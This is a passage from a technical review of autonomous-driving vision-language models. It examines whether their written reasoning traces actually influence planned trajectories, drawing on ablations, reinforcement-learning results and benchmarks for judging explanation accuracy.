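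The way to test for better features is to train with traces and plan without them. nuVLA passes that test, since its action expert never reads any text and its score still rose by 8.3 points. Huang and colleagues also trained a version whose action expert reads a trace that the model writes while driving, and compared it with the version that had the same decision labels but skipped the writing:

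| Version trained with decision labels | Planning score | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plans without writing | 70.9 | 202 ms |
| Writes a meta-action and a trace first | 70.2 | 1,712 ms |

Writing the reasoning during the test took more than eight times as long as leaving it out and brought no benefit. Poutine's results, described earlier, were similar. Training with language raised its rater score, but writing the reasoning during the test lowered the score slightly. For these two models, nearly all of the benefit came from training.

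Computation may matter more in other designs. The traces in Neuro-Symbolic Drive calculate a stop step by step, and a model that skips those steps would have to do the same calculation internally. A direct test would replace the trace with an equal number of meaningless tokens, during both training and driving. If the path improved as much as it does with real traces, the improvement would not depend on the words. None of the comparisons in this section included this test.

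Extra information is much harder to rule out. The spatial labels in nuReasoning contain the later movements of other road users, as well as positions and speeds from laser scanners, which nuVLA doesn't have as an input. These labels give no reason for any manoeuvre, yet training on them produced two-thirds of the total gain. A conventional system trained to detect objects and predict their motion would learn much the same facts without language. Researchers could test whether the sentences matter by giving the baseline these facts as numerical targets and measuring how much of the gap remains.

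Decision labels need a different control. Each label's manoeuvre matches the recorded trajectory, which the baseline also learns from, but a large teacher model chose the causes and people corrected them. Researchers could keep the manoeuvres and swap the causes between clips, so that the label for the stopped-truck clip reads "move left because a cyclist is riding on the right". If a model trained on the swapped causes planned as well as one trained on the true causes, the true causes would have contributed nothing.

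Alpamayo-R1's meta-actions are already close to such a control, because they contain only information that is in the recorded trajectory. Their 6.6 cm improvement in hard scenes must therefore come from better features, computation, or more variety among the six attempts. The other 6 cm came with the full traces, which also include the teacher's judgement of what caused the manoeuvre, so extra information could explain that part of the improvement.

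NVIDIA's comparison doesn't show whether the 12% gain in hard scenes comes from training on reasoning traces or from writing a trace before planning, because each version wrote the same kind of output in the test as in training. NVIDIA didn't test a version that learns from full traces in some samples and empty ones in others, then plans with an empty trace. If such a version kept the gain, the car could have the better path in 29 ms instead of 99 ms.

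## Comparisons in which reasoning adds little or nothing

Many of the gains described so far come from paths of five or six seconds, often in scenes chosen for their difficulty. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues tested three-second paths in a broader mix of traffic and found no gain from reasoning. They propose that the reasoning in such models is a by-product of training and has little influence on the path.

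### DriveMind: removing the inputs

Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving with maps and labelled road users. The researchers classify about 34% of the samples as hard, such as turns and crossings with pedestrians, and 27% as simple, such as waiting in traffic.

The model receives current images from eight cameras and a block of text that the researchers call priors. The text gives the car's current velocity, its positions and velocities over the last three seconds, and a point on the route ahead. In the published example, that point is about 30 m ahead and 11 m to the left, so the text alone shows which way the route bends. The model writes its reasoning, then a position and velocity for every 0.2 seconds.

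GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning traces for training. It received the labelled positions of nearby objects, the lanes, the traffic light states and the path the human driver was about to take. Each trace describes the scene in detail and ends with a driving decision.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on versions of this dataset with different parts removed. They tested each copy on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios, 200 from each of 14 types. The table gives the results at three seconds, where higher scores are better.

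| Model trained with | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE | FDE | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images and all priors | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m | 1.02 m | 2.15% |
| Images and all priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m | 1.02 m | 2.55% |
| All priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m | 0.98 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 m | 2.08 m | 5.09% |
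| Reasoning and images, no history or current velocity | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 m | 4.05 m | 5.27% |
| Reasoning and images, no priors | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m | 4.60 m | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning changed the open-loop score by 0.02 points. Removing both the reasoning and the images also made no meaningful difference. The result was similar with a different base model, LLaVA-1.6, which scored 92.22 with reasoning and images and 93.03 with neither.

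The collision rate was slightly lower with reasoning (2.15%) than without it (2.55%), but over 2,800 scenarios that is a difference of only about 11 collisions, which could easily be chance.

The bottom row shows how much the priors matter, but it doesn't measure the value of reasoning. That would require a comparison with a model trained on images alone. The drop to 54.56 was also almost unavoidable, because images from a single moment don't show how fast the car is moving, and no description of the scene could supply that speed. An FDE of 4.60 m after three seconds is about what a speed error of 1.5 m/s would produce.

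### Why recent motion is enough for three seconds

A car travelling at a constant 10 m/s covers 30 m in three seconds. If the driver instead starts braking gently, at 1 m/s², the car ends up only 4.5 m short of that point, and the difference after one second is 0.5 m. Recent positions also show whether the car is already braking or turning, which reduces the uncertainty further.

In DriveMind, the model without images missed the recorded position by an average of 0.08 m after one second, 0.38 m after two and 0.98 m after three. Images and reasoning together could therefore reduce the average error at three seconds by at most 0.98 m.

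This shortcut also explains some results that look like scene understanding. When the recorded car was waiting for a pedestrian to cross, the model without images scored 90.81 in open-loop evaluation, compared with 90.14 for the model with images and reasoning. A car that has already stopped for a pedestrian will usually stay stopped for a few more seconds, so a model can plan correctly without detecting the pedestrian. In left turns, the route point similarly helps a model plan without images.

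Researchers had found the shortcut in driving models that don't use language. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, the network without cameras mentioned at the start, which had an average distance error about 20% lower than that of camera-based methods. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) then tested VAD, a camera-based planner that also received the car's speed. Blank images raised VAD's average error on nuScenes from 0.37 m to only 0.46 m, while halving the reported speed raised it to 3.19 m.

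Reasoning traces therefore didn't create the shortcut. A model learns it because training rewards closeness to the recorded path, and recent motion is the easiest way to predict that path. The shortcut fails when the driver is about to do something new. Just before a car moves out to pass a stopped truck, for example, its recent motion still points straight at the truck. NVIDIA selects such moments by placing the keyframe half a second before the reaction, whereas ordinary sampling also includes many moments when the manoeuvre is already under way.

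### Changing the decision, the images and the reported speed

When testing the fully trained model, Song and colleagues also replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let it continue with the trajectory. The open-loop score was 92.39, compared with 92.56 for the unaltered text. Replacing the images with a contradictory scene gave a score of 92.36.

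If the path had followed the false decisions closely, many of the plans should have become much worse. However, the open-loop score is too coarse to detect moderate changes. It combines five pass-or-fail marks:

$$\text{Score}=100\times M\times\frac{2A+2F+H_A+H_F}{6}$$

$A$ and $F$ are 1 if the average ADE and FDE in a scenario are at most 8 m. $H_A$ and $H_F$ are 1 if the average and final heading errors are at most 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees. $M$ is 1 if no more than 30% of the plans contain a point over 6 m from the recording.

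Suppose the recorded driver kept a constant speed, but the swapped text is an instruction to slow down, and the model brakes at 1 m/s². The plan ends 4.5 m short and still receives the full score. The swap test therefore rules out a large, frequent effect of the decision, but not a small one. Measuring how far the path moved would have been more informative.

The attention analysis is weaker evidence. Attention weights determine how strongly a transformer draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. While the model wrote its trajectory, these shares of attention went to the main sources:

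| Source | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Priors | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| The model's own reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected, but the reasoning received more attention than the priors in two of the three layers, and about a fifth of all attention in the final one. High attention wouldn't prove influence, because a model can attend to a token without the token changing the output. Low attention to images is also ambiguous, since earlier layers may already have copied image information into the text tokens.

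In their other test, the researchers add a false sideways component to the reported velocity, equal to a fixed fraction of the car's speed, and leave the images unchanged. The deviation is the distance between the plan's end points before and after the change. The ratio compares this deviation with the distance the car would drift if it followed the false velocity for three seconds.

| False sideways velocity | Average deviation | Average ratio |
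|---|---|---|
| 2% of speed | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

For a car at 10 m/s, a 10% change means 1 m/s sideways, or 3 m of drift in three seconds. At the average ratio, the planned end point would move about 6.5 m. GPT-4o, which the researchers had not trained on driving, had a ratio of 1.35 at the same setting.

Song and colleagues call the change minor and plausible, but it may be reasonable for a model to respond strongly to it. Cars rarely slide sideways, so in recorded driving a sideways velocity of 10% probably signals a turn. That would explain why the path moved further than the false velocity alone would carry it. The test shows that the model relies more on its reported motion than on its cameras, which is dangerous if a sensor fails, but it doesn't by itself show that the text has no effect.

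In some cases, the path changed but the text stayed the same. In one example, the reasoning correctly stated that the car should remain stopped at a red light, but the trajectory swerved sideways. The researchers also mirrored the sideways motion in the car's past path, so that a drift from the left became a drift from the right. In all the samples they inspected by hand, the reasoning still described the correct manoeuvre, but the trajectory went the other way. These contradictions are the strongest evidence in the study because they show that the path follows the car's recent motion when the text conflicts with it.

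### Reinforcement learning with the wrong rewards

The researchers ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 1,000 further samples, with rewards for accurate positions, accurate velocities and the required format. The score of the model that had already learned to reason from DriveMind fell slightly, from 92.56 to 92.25.

They also applied GRPO directly to the base model, which had no fine-tuning on driving. With priors, its open-loop score rose from 31.50 to 77.84, but a version without priors scored only 27.84. The paper describes this version as falling well below the base model, which is true of its open-loop score and its collision rate, which rose from 9.87% to 20.41%. But its ADE fell from 7.02 to 5.39 m and its closed-loop score rose from 36.99 to 55.44, so it did learn something about planning from images.

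None of these rewards depended on the content of the reasoning, so the researchers added one for mentioning important objects, such as traffic lights and nearby pedestrians. The models learned to mention more than 70% of them, but the fine-tuned model's path still shifted by 5.77 m in the 10% velocity test, almost as much as before.

A model can name every object and still plan from its recent motion, so this reward put little pressure on it to change how it planned. The researchers didn't reward agreement between the stated manoeuvre and the path, although doing so raised consistency in NVIDIA's and WorkDrive's experiments. Two plausible kinds of reward failed to connect the reasoning to the path in the researchers' runs, but that doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general would fail.

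### Is the reasoning only a by-product?

Song and colleagues call their explanation the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. In their view, current training methods lead models to plan from recent motion and the route, and to produce reasoning that sounds right but doesn't cause the plan.

Manalu and colleagues object that comparing models trained with and without reasoning can't show whether the reasoning text influences the plan. Such a comparison tests whether learning to write traces improves planning. A model could rely heavily on its own text and still plan no better than a model without any, if the text only repeats what the other inputs already provide. The tests with swapped decisions and mirrored histories partly answer this objection, because they change the inputs to one fixed model. Their results suggest that the text has only a weak influence, though this evidence is limited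 to a coarse score and a hand inspection.

The short horizon is a more serious problem, though a longer one doesn't automatically solve it. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested a small network on nuPlan over eight seconds. Given only the car's current state, the network had an open-loop score of 69. Adding two seconds of history raised the score to 72, and adding the centre line of the route raised it to 86. The network then outscored three learned planners that used much richer information about the scene, even though it received no information about other road users.

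The shortcut failed in closed loop. In 15-second simulations, versions of the same network scored between 34 and 54, while a rule-based planner that reacted to other vehicles scored 92 or 93. DriveMind's model without images scored 92.54 in closed loop, but over a three-second horizon. Over a longer drive, it would probably score much lower, and reasoning could improve the result more.

DriveMind's result also holds for scenes that the researchers classify as hard, where the full model scored 91.31 and the model without images scored 91.53. But these scenes involve common manoeuvres, such as starting a turn, changing lanes or following a long vehicle. A model can still predict most of what the driver will do from the recent path and the route point. Scenes with a flock of birds or a closed lane would be a better test, because neither appears in those priors.

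The traces may have been poor training data. GPT-4.1 wrote them with access to the future path and was instructed to hide this by using predictive language. In the published example, one stated reason for continuing left is that the car's velocity has recently been changing in that direction. A model trained on such a trace learns nothing it couldn't get from the priors. Human reviewers rejected only 2 of about 5,000 traces, compared with roughly 15% of the decision labels in nuReasoning. The researchers attribute the low rejection rate to the detailed facts GPT-4.1 received, but the reviewers may also have approved any reason that fitted the known path.

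However, the text should have been more useful during training because hindsight let it include a decision based on the correct future. The model still learned to plan without relying on the text, most likely because the priors already predicted the next three seconds well enough. The hypothesis therefore fits these models and this test, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to driving models that reason in general.

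### NoRD: fixing the training instead of adding reasoning

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *NORD*, asked whether a model could do well on harder benchmarks without reasoning labels. Their 3-billion-parameter model, NoRD, receives images from three forward-facing cameras, the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left". It outputs eight trajectory tokens for NAVSIM's four-second path and no text.

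After supervised fine-tuning on 80,000 NAVSIM samples, the model's PDM score was 76.66. Standard GRPO, with the PDM score as the main reward, raised it to 77.18. The researchers then changed one part of the reinforcement learning formula, without adding reasoning labels, and the score rose to 85.62.

They used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model produces four paths along a straight road, with rewards of 0.96, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.94. At a sharp turn, two of its paths succeed with rewards of 0.9 and two leave the road and get 0. With the division, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both scenes, so a trivial improvement on the straight road counts as much as staying on the road in the turn. Without it, the advantages are ±0.01 on the straight road and ±0.45 in the turn.

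*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO for language models that solve mathematics problems. It also removes a division by the length of each answer, which hardly matters for NoRD because correct answers all have the same number of tokens. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the size of the bias for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, standard GRPO gives a small improvement in $p$ a weight of

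$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The weight is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it is 2. At $p=0.95$ it is about 4.6, so an improvement in a scene the model nearly always handles counts more than twice as much as one in a scene it handles half the time. The weight is just as high for scenes where the model nearly always fails.

The subscores show what changed in NoRD:

| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Time-to-collision margin | PDM score |
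|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 96.45 | 86.37 | 71.58 | 90.37 | 76.66 |
| GRPO | 91.89 | 90.12 | 80.06 | 80.13 | 77.18 |
| Dr. GRPO | 97.56 | 94.92 | 79.30 | 93.53 | 85.62 |

Rawal and colleagues say that standard GRPO failed to learn from scenes with widely varying rewards. It still changed the model's driving considerably. The car made more progress and left the road less often, but it collided more, so the total score barely changed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which may have encouraged this trade-off. In easy scenes, where every path is safe, rewards differ largely because of progress, and the division magnifies those differences.

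The Dr. GRPO run also dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and used different limits on the size of each update. The comparison isolates the effect of the division only if the standard GRPO run had the same settings.

On Waymo's recordings of rare situations, NoRD had a rater feedback score of 7.709 after supervised training on 12,000 samples and reinforcement learning on about 450. Three models that use reasoning, Poutine, HMVLM and AutoVLA, scored 7.986, 7.736 and 7.556. The NoRD paper reports a lower ADE for NoRD than for its competitors, but its table gives Poutine 1.21 m at three seconds and NoRD 1.25 m.

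The models compared with NoRD come from other groups and differ in training data, cameras and reinforcement learning. On NAVSIM, AutoVLA scored 89.1, 3.5 points more than NoRD, but it had more training data and four times as many camera frames. Nobody trained NoRD with reasoning labels, so its results show that a model can be competitive without them but don't measure how much they would have added. The NoRD researchers say that their work doesn't rule out a benefit from reasoning.

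The paper also reports a PDM score of 92.4, but the benchmark got this by scoring six paths for each scene and keeping only the best, which a moving car can't do. AutoVLA scored slightly lower, 92.1, under the same rule. The figure to compare with ordinary results is 85.6.

Even that figure doesn't show that NoRD reacts well to traffic, because a planner can score 5 points higher without seeing the current traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) removed the cameras from DrivoR, a strong NAVSIM planner, and instead gave it stored image features from earlier drives through the same location, which show the road but not the current traffic. It scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features.

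The AdaThinkDrive results discussed earlier are a better-controlled test of NoRD's main idea. On NAVSIM, the version that always reasoned led the version that never did by 2.9 points before reinforcement learning, but by only 0.6 afterwards. Better reinforcement learning seems to replace much of what reasoning contributes on NAVSIM, so a gain measured after supervised fine-tuning may largely disappear by the end of training.

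### Horizon, scenes and inputs

The Alpamayo-R1 and DriveMind results conflict less than they appear to. Even in hard scenes, most of Alpamayo-R1's gain from reasoning appeared after the first three seconds. DriveMind covers only the first three seconds and includes many easy scenes, so a similar benefit would have been very hard to detect.

An average can also hide a benefit that appears in only a few scenes. When Li and colleagues added training on recognising lane and road boundaries, their planner's collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% in straight driving. Turns made up only about 13% of the test set, so the overall collision rate rose. Reasoning could similarly help at a blocked lane but add nothing, or a little noise, on an open road.

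Written reasoning doesn't necessarily help, even in difficult scenes. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested published models on part of a new collection of a thousand recordings of rare situations, such as accidents and road closures. They rated each path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06, while the best of three models without reasoning scored 3.52. But removing the reasoning changed the scores of four models by no more than 0.16 points, and three of the four improved slightly. So the text Alpamayo 2 writes in rare scenes doesn't explain its higher score. The advantage could come from what the model learned from traces during training, as with nuVLA, or from a larger network and more data.

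The benefit of reasoning also depends on the available inputs, because text can only help if it adds something to them. On Waymo's data, reasoning helped AutoVLA most when the model had one camera and no driving pretraining. *CausalDriveBench* similarly reports that inserted text changed OpenREAD's path slightly, but only when the researchers had removed the images.

None of these factors fully explains why DriveMind's labels had no effect while nuReasoning's raised the planning score by 8.3 points. Both sets of labels describe nearby objects and state a decision, so the type of label probably isn't the reason. nuReasoning selected clips in which the driver reacted to something unusual and scored the path after five seconds.

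A direct test would train four models, one for each combination of with or without reasoning and with or without recent motion, including the combination missing from DriveMind. It should use scenes in which a trained planner without cameras fails, since recent motion isn't enough to solve those. The models would then have to drive in closed loop long enough for a wrong decision to have consequences.

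## Testing whether the explanation is right about the scene

An explanation that doesn't improve the path may still be worth having if it is true. Its accuracy needs a separate score, because a good driving score doesn't show that the explanation is true. As *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) points out, a model can also reach a good path through the shortcuts described earlier.

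### Counting shared words

The oldest scores count the words an explanation shares with a human-written reference. The best known, BLEU, calculates the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The car stops because the light is red, not because the pedestrian is waiting." A model writes "The car stops because the pedestrian is waiting, not because the light is red." It names the opposite cause, but all 14 of its words are in the reference, along with 12 of its 13 pairs, 10 of its 12 triples and 6 of its 11 runs of four:

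$$\text{BLEU}=\left(\frac{14}{14}\times\frac{12}{13}\times\frac{10}{12}\times\frac{6}{11}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.80$$

Another model correctly writes "We must wait for the signal to change." This sentence shares only the word "the" with the reference and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0.

*DriveLM* (2023) noted that BLEU is insensitive to meaning and added a grade from a GPT model. *DriveBLIP2* (2025) still scored explanations with BLEU and three related measures, but it also checked whether the system had identified the right critical object.

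*LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such scores match human opinion. People rated 17 models' answers to questions about short driving clips, and the researchers compared each model's average rating with its automatic score.

| Score | Rank correlation with people | Correct verdicts on single answers | Time for the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.835 | – | 0.1 s |
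| CIDEr | 0.853 | – | 0.2 s |
| METEOR | 0.876 | – | 8 s |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.941 | 90.6% | 812 s |
| Lingo-Judge | 0.950 | 95.0% | 10.5 s |

The first three scores, which count words, ranked whole models fairly well, probably because many of the scores' errors average out over hundreds of answers. Averaging doesn't help when checking whether a single explanation is true.

Lingo-Judge is a small text classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, given the question and a human answer. It compares the answer with each of two human answers and keeps the higher probability. It doesn't receive the video, so it may reject a true answer that neither person gave. Marcu and colleagues trained it on their early models' answers to the benchmark's questions, so it may be less accurate for a model that writes differently.

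### What a model judge receives

Most recent benchmarks use a general-purpose language model as the judge. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), GPT-3.5 grades whether the answer is correct and coherent and whether the explanation supports it. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the DriveLMM-o1 benchmark's judge, which gives marks from 1 to 10 for qualities such as common sense and respect for traffic rules. This judge receives the question, the reference and the model's response but no image, so if the response mentions a cyclist that the reference doesn't, the judge can't tell whether the cyclist was really there.

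*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) gives its judge the images and the cause of the accident identified by experts, and scores false claims of risk separately. This is a better design, though the judge can still misread an image. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) lists two further weaknesses of model judges: they prefer long answers and tend to overlook faulty logic. Both weaknesses would favour the long staged explanations that some driving models write.

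A single grade also doesn't show what went wrong. The judge in *Drive-P2D* (2026) sorts mistakes into categories, including invented objects, misjudged distances and the wrong priority among competing demands. For *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), people scored explanations, giving up to two points each for using visible evidence, inventing nothing, being specific and reaching a conclusion that follows. The paper calls the total a "causal-faithfulness score", but in the terms used here it measures accuracy and plausibility, because an explanation could earn all eight points without influencing the path.

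Foutter and colleagues edit a hazard into the images of 66 scenes, so they know what a good explanation has to mention and depend less on reference texts.

### Active causes, dormant objects and distractors

*CausalDriveBench* replaces free text with questions that have fixed answers, most of them about which objects affect the car. It sorts the visible objects in a scene into three groups. An object $X$ is active if its absence over the last two seconds would have changed the car's motion:

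$$\text{active}(X)\iff S(G)\neq S(G^{-X})$$

Here $G$ is the scene, $G^{-X}$ is the same scene without $X$, and $S$ is the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading. A dormant object has no effect now but could have one after a single realistic move within half a second. Everything else is a distractor. For a car driving through a green light, the light is active, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb is dormant, and a car parked on the shoulder is a distractor, even if it looks large in the image.

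Like the causal links in CASCADE, these labels are judgements rather than results of experiments. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed them for 3,189 moments from nuScenes, and people reviewed every one and corrected 46%. Most corrections changed an object's group, usually from cause to distractor, so a strong general model also labels too many objects as causes. When two annotators labelled 50 moments separately, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 for distractors but only 0.63 for dormant objects.

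The finished benchmark has 7,285 questions, 47% of them about distractors, 33% about active causes and 20% about dormant objects. Five in six are yes-or-no questions and the rest have four options. One four-option question asks what is allowing the car to turn left: the green light, a tanker that has left a gap, a car behind or an empty crossing. Other questions ask whether the car would drive differently if an object disappeared or had behaved differently. In an independent audit of 365 questions, three had a wrong answer.

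### How thirteen models did

Three of the models are general-purpose and ten were built for driving. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, also graded the models' written reasons from 0 to 2. The last two columns give ADE in metres over three seconds, first for the recorded scene and then for an altered scene, which is explained below.

| Model | Correct answers | Active causes | Distractors | Reasoning grade | ADE, recorded | ADE, altered |
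|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General* | | | | | | |
| Cosmos-Reason-2 | 70.6% | 68.7% | 72.0% | 1.19 | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 56.7% | 73.5% | 1.35 | 3.68 | 5.76 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 62.9% | 64.7% | 64.3% | 1.19 | 7.71 | 4.81 |
| *Driving* | | | | | | |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% | 1.06 | 1.27 | 5.69 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 69.8% | 60.8% | 1.18 | 3.97 | 4.34 |
| ORION | 57.3% | 30.3% | 78.1% | 0.19 | 8.10 | 7.88 |
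| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 65.9% | 47.5% | 1.12 | 0.68 | 2.90 |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 69.9% | 45.9% | 1.25 | 1.19 | 4.30 |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 56.6% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 5.43 | 4.53 |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 50.6% | 34.5% | 0.71 | 2.91 | 1.97 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 46.4% | 32.7% | 0.71 | 1.31 | 2.70 |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 44.7% | 26.2% | 0.71 | 4.65 | 5.07 |
| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 30.9% | 20.9% | 0.65 | 5.39 | 4.51 |

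Random guessing would score 45.8%. The general models averaged 66.5% and the driving models 48.3%, a gap of 18 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because several of the driving models were built on older, weaker language models. In a fairer comparison, with general models from the same family, OpenREAD lost 2 points, RecogDrive 9, UniDrive-VLA 11 and Alpamayo 1.5 lost 34. Driving training does seem to lower scores, but a developer can keep the loss small. Reward design may explain the differences, according to the paper, since OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers regardless of the path, but nobody retrained a model to test this.

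Some of the lowest scores also reflect trouble with the answer format. The scoring program looks for "yes", "no" or a letter and counts anything else as wrong. ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right but 68.7% of the yes-or-no ones. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9% here, worse than chance, yet by NVIDIA's figures it scores 74.2 on LingoQA, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-VL 32B at 72.2. LingoQA's questions are different and perhaps easier, but Alpamayo 1.5 probably understands more than its score here suggests.

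Driving models scored on average 6.8 points higher on active causes than on distractors, while general models scored 6.5 points lower on active causes. Without ORION, whose format problem distorts the average, the gap for driving models is about 13 points. *CausalDriveBench* concludes that driving models tend to treat conspicuous objects, such as a truck on a parallel road, as causes.

A tendency to answer "yes" could explain some of this bias. Most distractor questions ask whether the object is causing the car's behaviour or whether removing it would change anything, and the right answer to both is "no". Alpamayo 1.5 got 17% of the first kind right and 38% of the second. A model that tends to answer "yes" would often get these questions wrong, however it interpreted the truck. Counting each model's yes and no answers across the benchmark would show how much of the bias comes from this tendency.

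The judges found that the written reasons of all 13 models rarely stated the conditions under which a cause would matter. The reasons averaged 0.54 out of 2 for this, compared with 1.16 for consistency with the answer. Reasons need their own score because a model can answer correctly and still explain poorly. ORION answered 57% of the questions correctly, but its reasons received a grade of 0.19.

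### Paths for a scene that has changed

For 1,000 of the questions, the benchmark includes a reference path for the altered scene. In one, the car is turning left and the prompt adds a person who steps onto the crossing. The model has to state whether it would brake or steer, then plan the next three seconds. The table's last column covers the 209 such questions. The other 791 are about what the car would have done in the recent past, over a shorter time, so their errors (3.09 m on average) aren't comparable.

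The average error was 3.70 m in the recorded scenes and 4.46 m in the altered ones. For UniDrive-VLA, the most accurate planner, the error rose from 0.68 m to 2.90 m. Across both kinds of question, RecogDrive left its path essentially unchanged in 89% of cases and ORION in 99%. WiseAD adapted best, changing its path suitably in 49% of cases, although it answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

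These errors are hard to interpret. An AI agent planned the reference paths and a program checked them for collisions, but a sensible driver might brake earlier or later. The camera images also still show an empty crossing, so a model that follows the images over a sentence about a pedestrian who isn't there may be behaving as its developers would want.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error in recorded scenes and correct answers was −0.1. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the paper's description of language and planning as "statistically decoupled" is too strong.

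### Five false reasons in one scene

The benchmark's researchers also replaced the reasoning itself in one scene, where the car accelerates straight through a green light. They tried five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light is red so brake at once, accelerate hard, turn left, and turn right. If the text controlled the path, the five paths would diverge.

Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed bunched together even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's recent motion. OpenREAD's paths responded only when they hid the images, and spread out most clearly when they hid the recent motion too. Alpamayo's path barely changed when they deleted only the reasoning.

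The paper calls the reasoning "ornamental", but one scene can't show that this is true in general. At an open junction with a green light, the images and recent motion leave little doubt about what to do, so a model might ignore false text there and still use its reasoning at a blocked lane. The paper also reports its results only as plotted curves and verbal grades such as "no effect", without distances. Oddly, Alpamayo didn't respond even when the text was the only input left. Either the model never uses the text, or the inserted text didn't reach the part that plans the path, and the test can't rule out the second explanation. The next section describes how Manalu and colleagues intervened on the text in many more scenes.

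### Current standings

NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) tests free-text explanations of rare situations, such as work zones and emergency scenes. A judge model called AlpaJudge compares each explanation with a hidden reference and outputs a probability, and the final score is the average. Entrants submit six explanations per event, but the ranking uses only the first.

GPT-5.5 scores 0.502 on this benchmark, Alpamayo 2 Super scores 0.433, and Alpamayo 1.5 scores 0.414. A score of 0.433 could come from explanations that are all half right or from a mixture of good and useless ones, so these scores aren't percentages of correct explanations. As with NVIDIA's labelling score, there is no result for a second human expert to compare them with.

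NVIDIA published these scores by August 2026. In October it removed 24 events from the test, leaving 260, because human annotations of the same clips had appeared in CASCADE. Later scores are therefore not strictly comparable with these, and entries to the public challenge may have scored higher.

The specialised model, Alpamayo 2 Super, leads on LingoQA with a score of 79.2, compared with 64.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56.0 for GPT-4o. But those two general models are older than GPT-5.5, for which NVIDIA lists no LingoQA score, so the results of the two benchmarks don't necessarily conflict.

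### Better explanations and better paths across versions

NVIDIA's figures for three generations of Alpamayo allow a rough comparison. The AlpaSim score measures closed-loop driving, and higher is better.

| Version | Reasoning score | LingoQA | minADE6 at 6.4 s | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | – | – | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.414 | 74.2 | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 0.433 | 79.2 | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

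From version 1.5 to 2 Super, every score improved, but the path error fell by only 5 mm, and the gain in simulation is within the stated uncertainty. The model also grew from 10 to 34 billion parameters, and its training video from 80,000 to about 115,000 hours. Either change could have improved both outputs. The large improvement in driving came between Alpamayo 1 and version 1.5, but Alpamayo 1 has no published reasoning score for comparison.

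Two versions can't establish a trend. Training experiments on a single model are better evidence, and they show that explanations can improve while the trajectory gets less accurate. NVIDIA's reasoning reward, for example, raised the grade of the text but worsened the average displacement error (ADE).

### Use to engineers and passengers

There is little evidence that reasoning traces help engineers in practice. NVIDIA says they help developers diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, but it doesn't report how many faults they found or how much time they saved. The claim is plausible for some faults. For example, if a car hits a stopped truck after the model writes "the road is clear", an engineer has a reason to check whether the model detected the truck. But if the model based the path on the car's recent motion rather than the text, the engineer could correct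 the text without fixing the fault.

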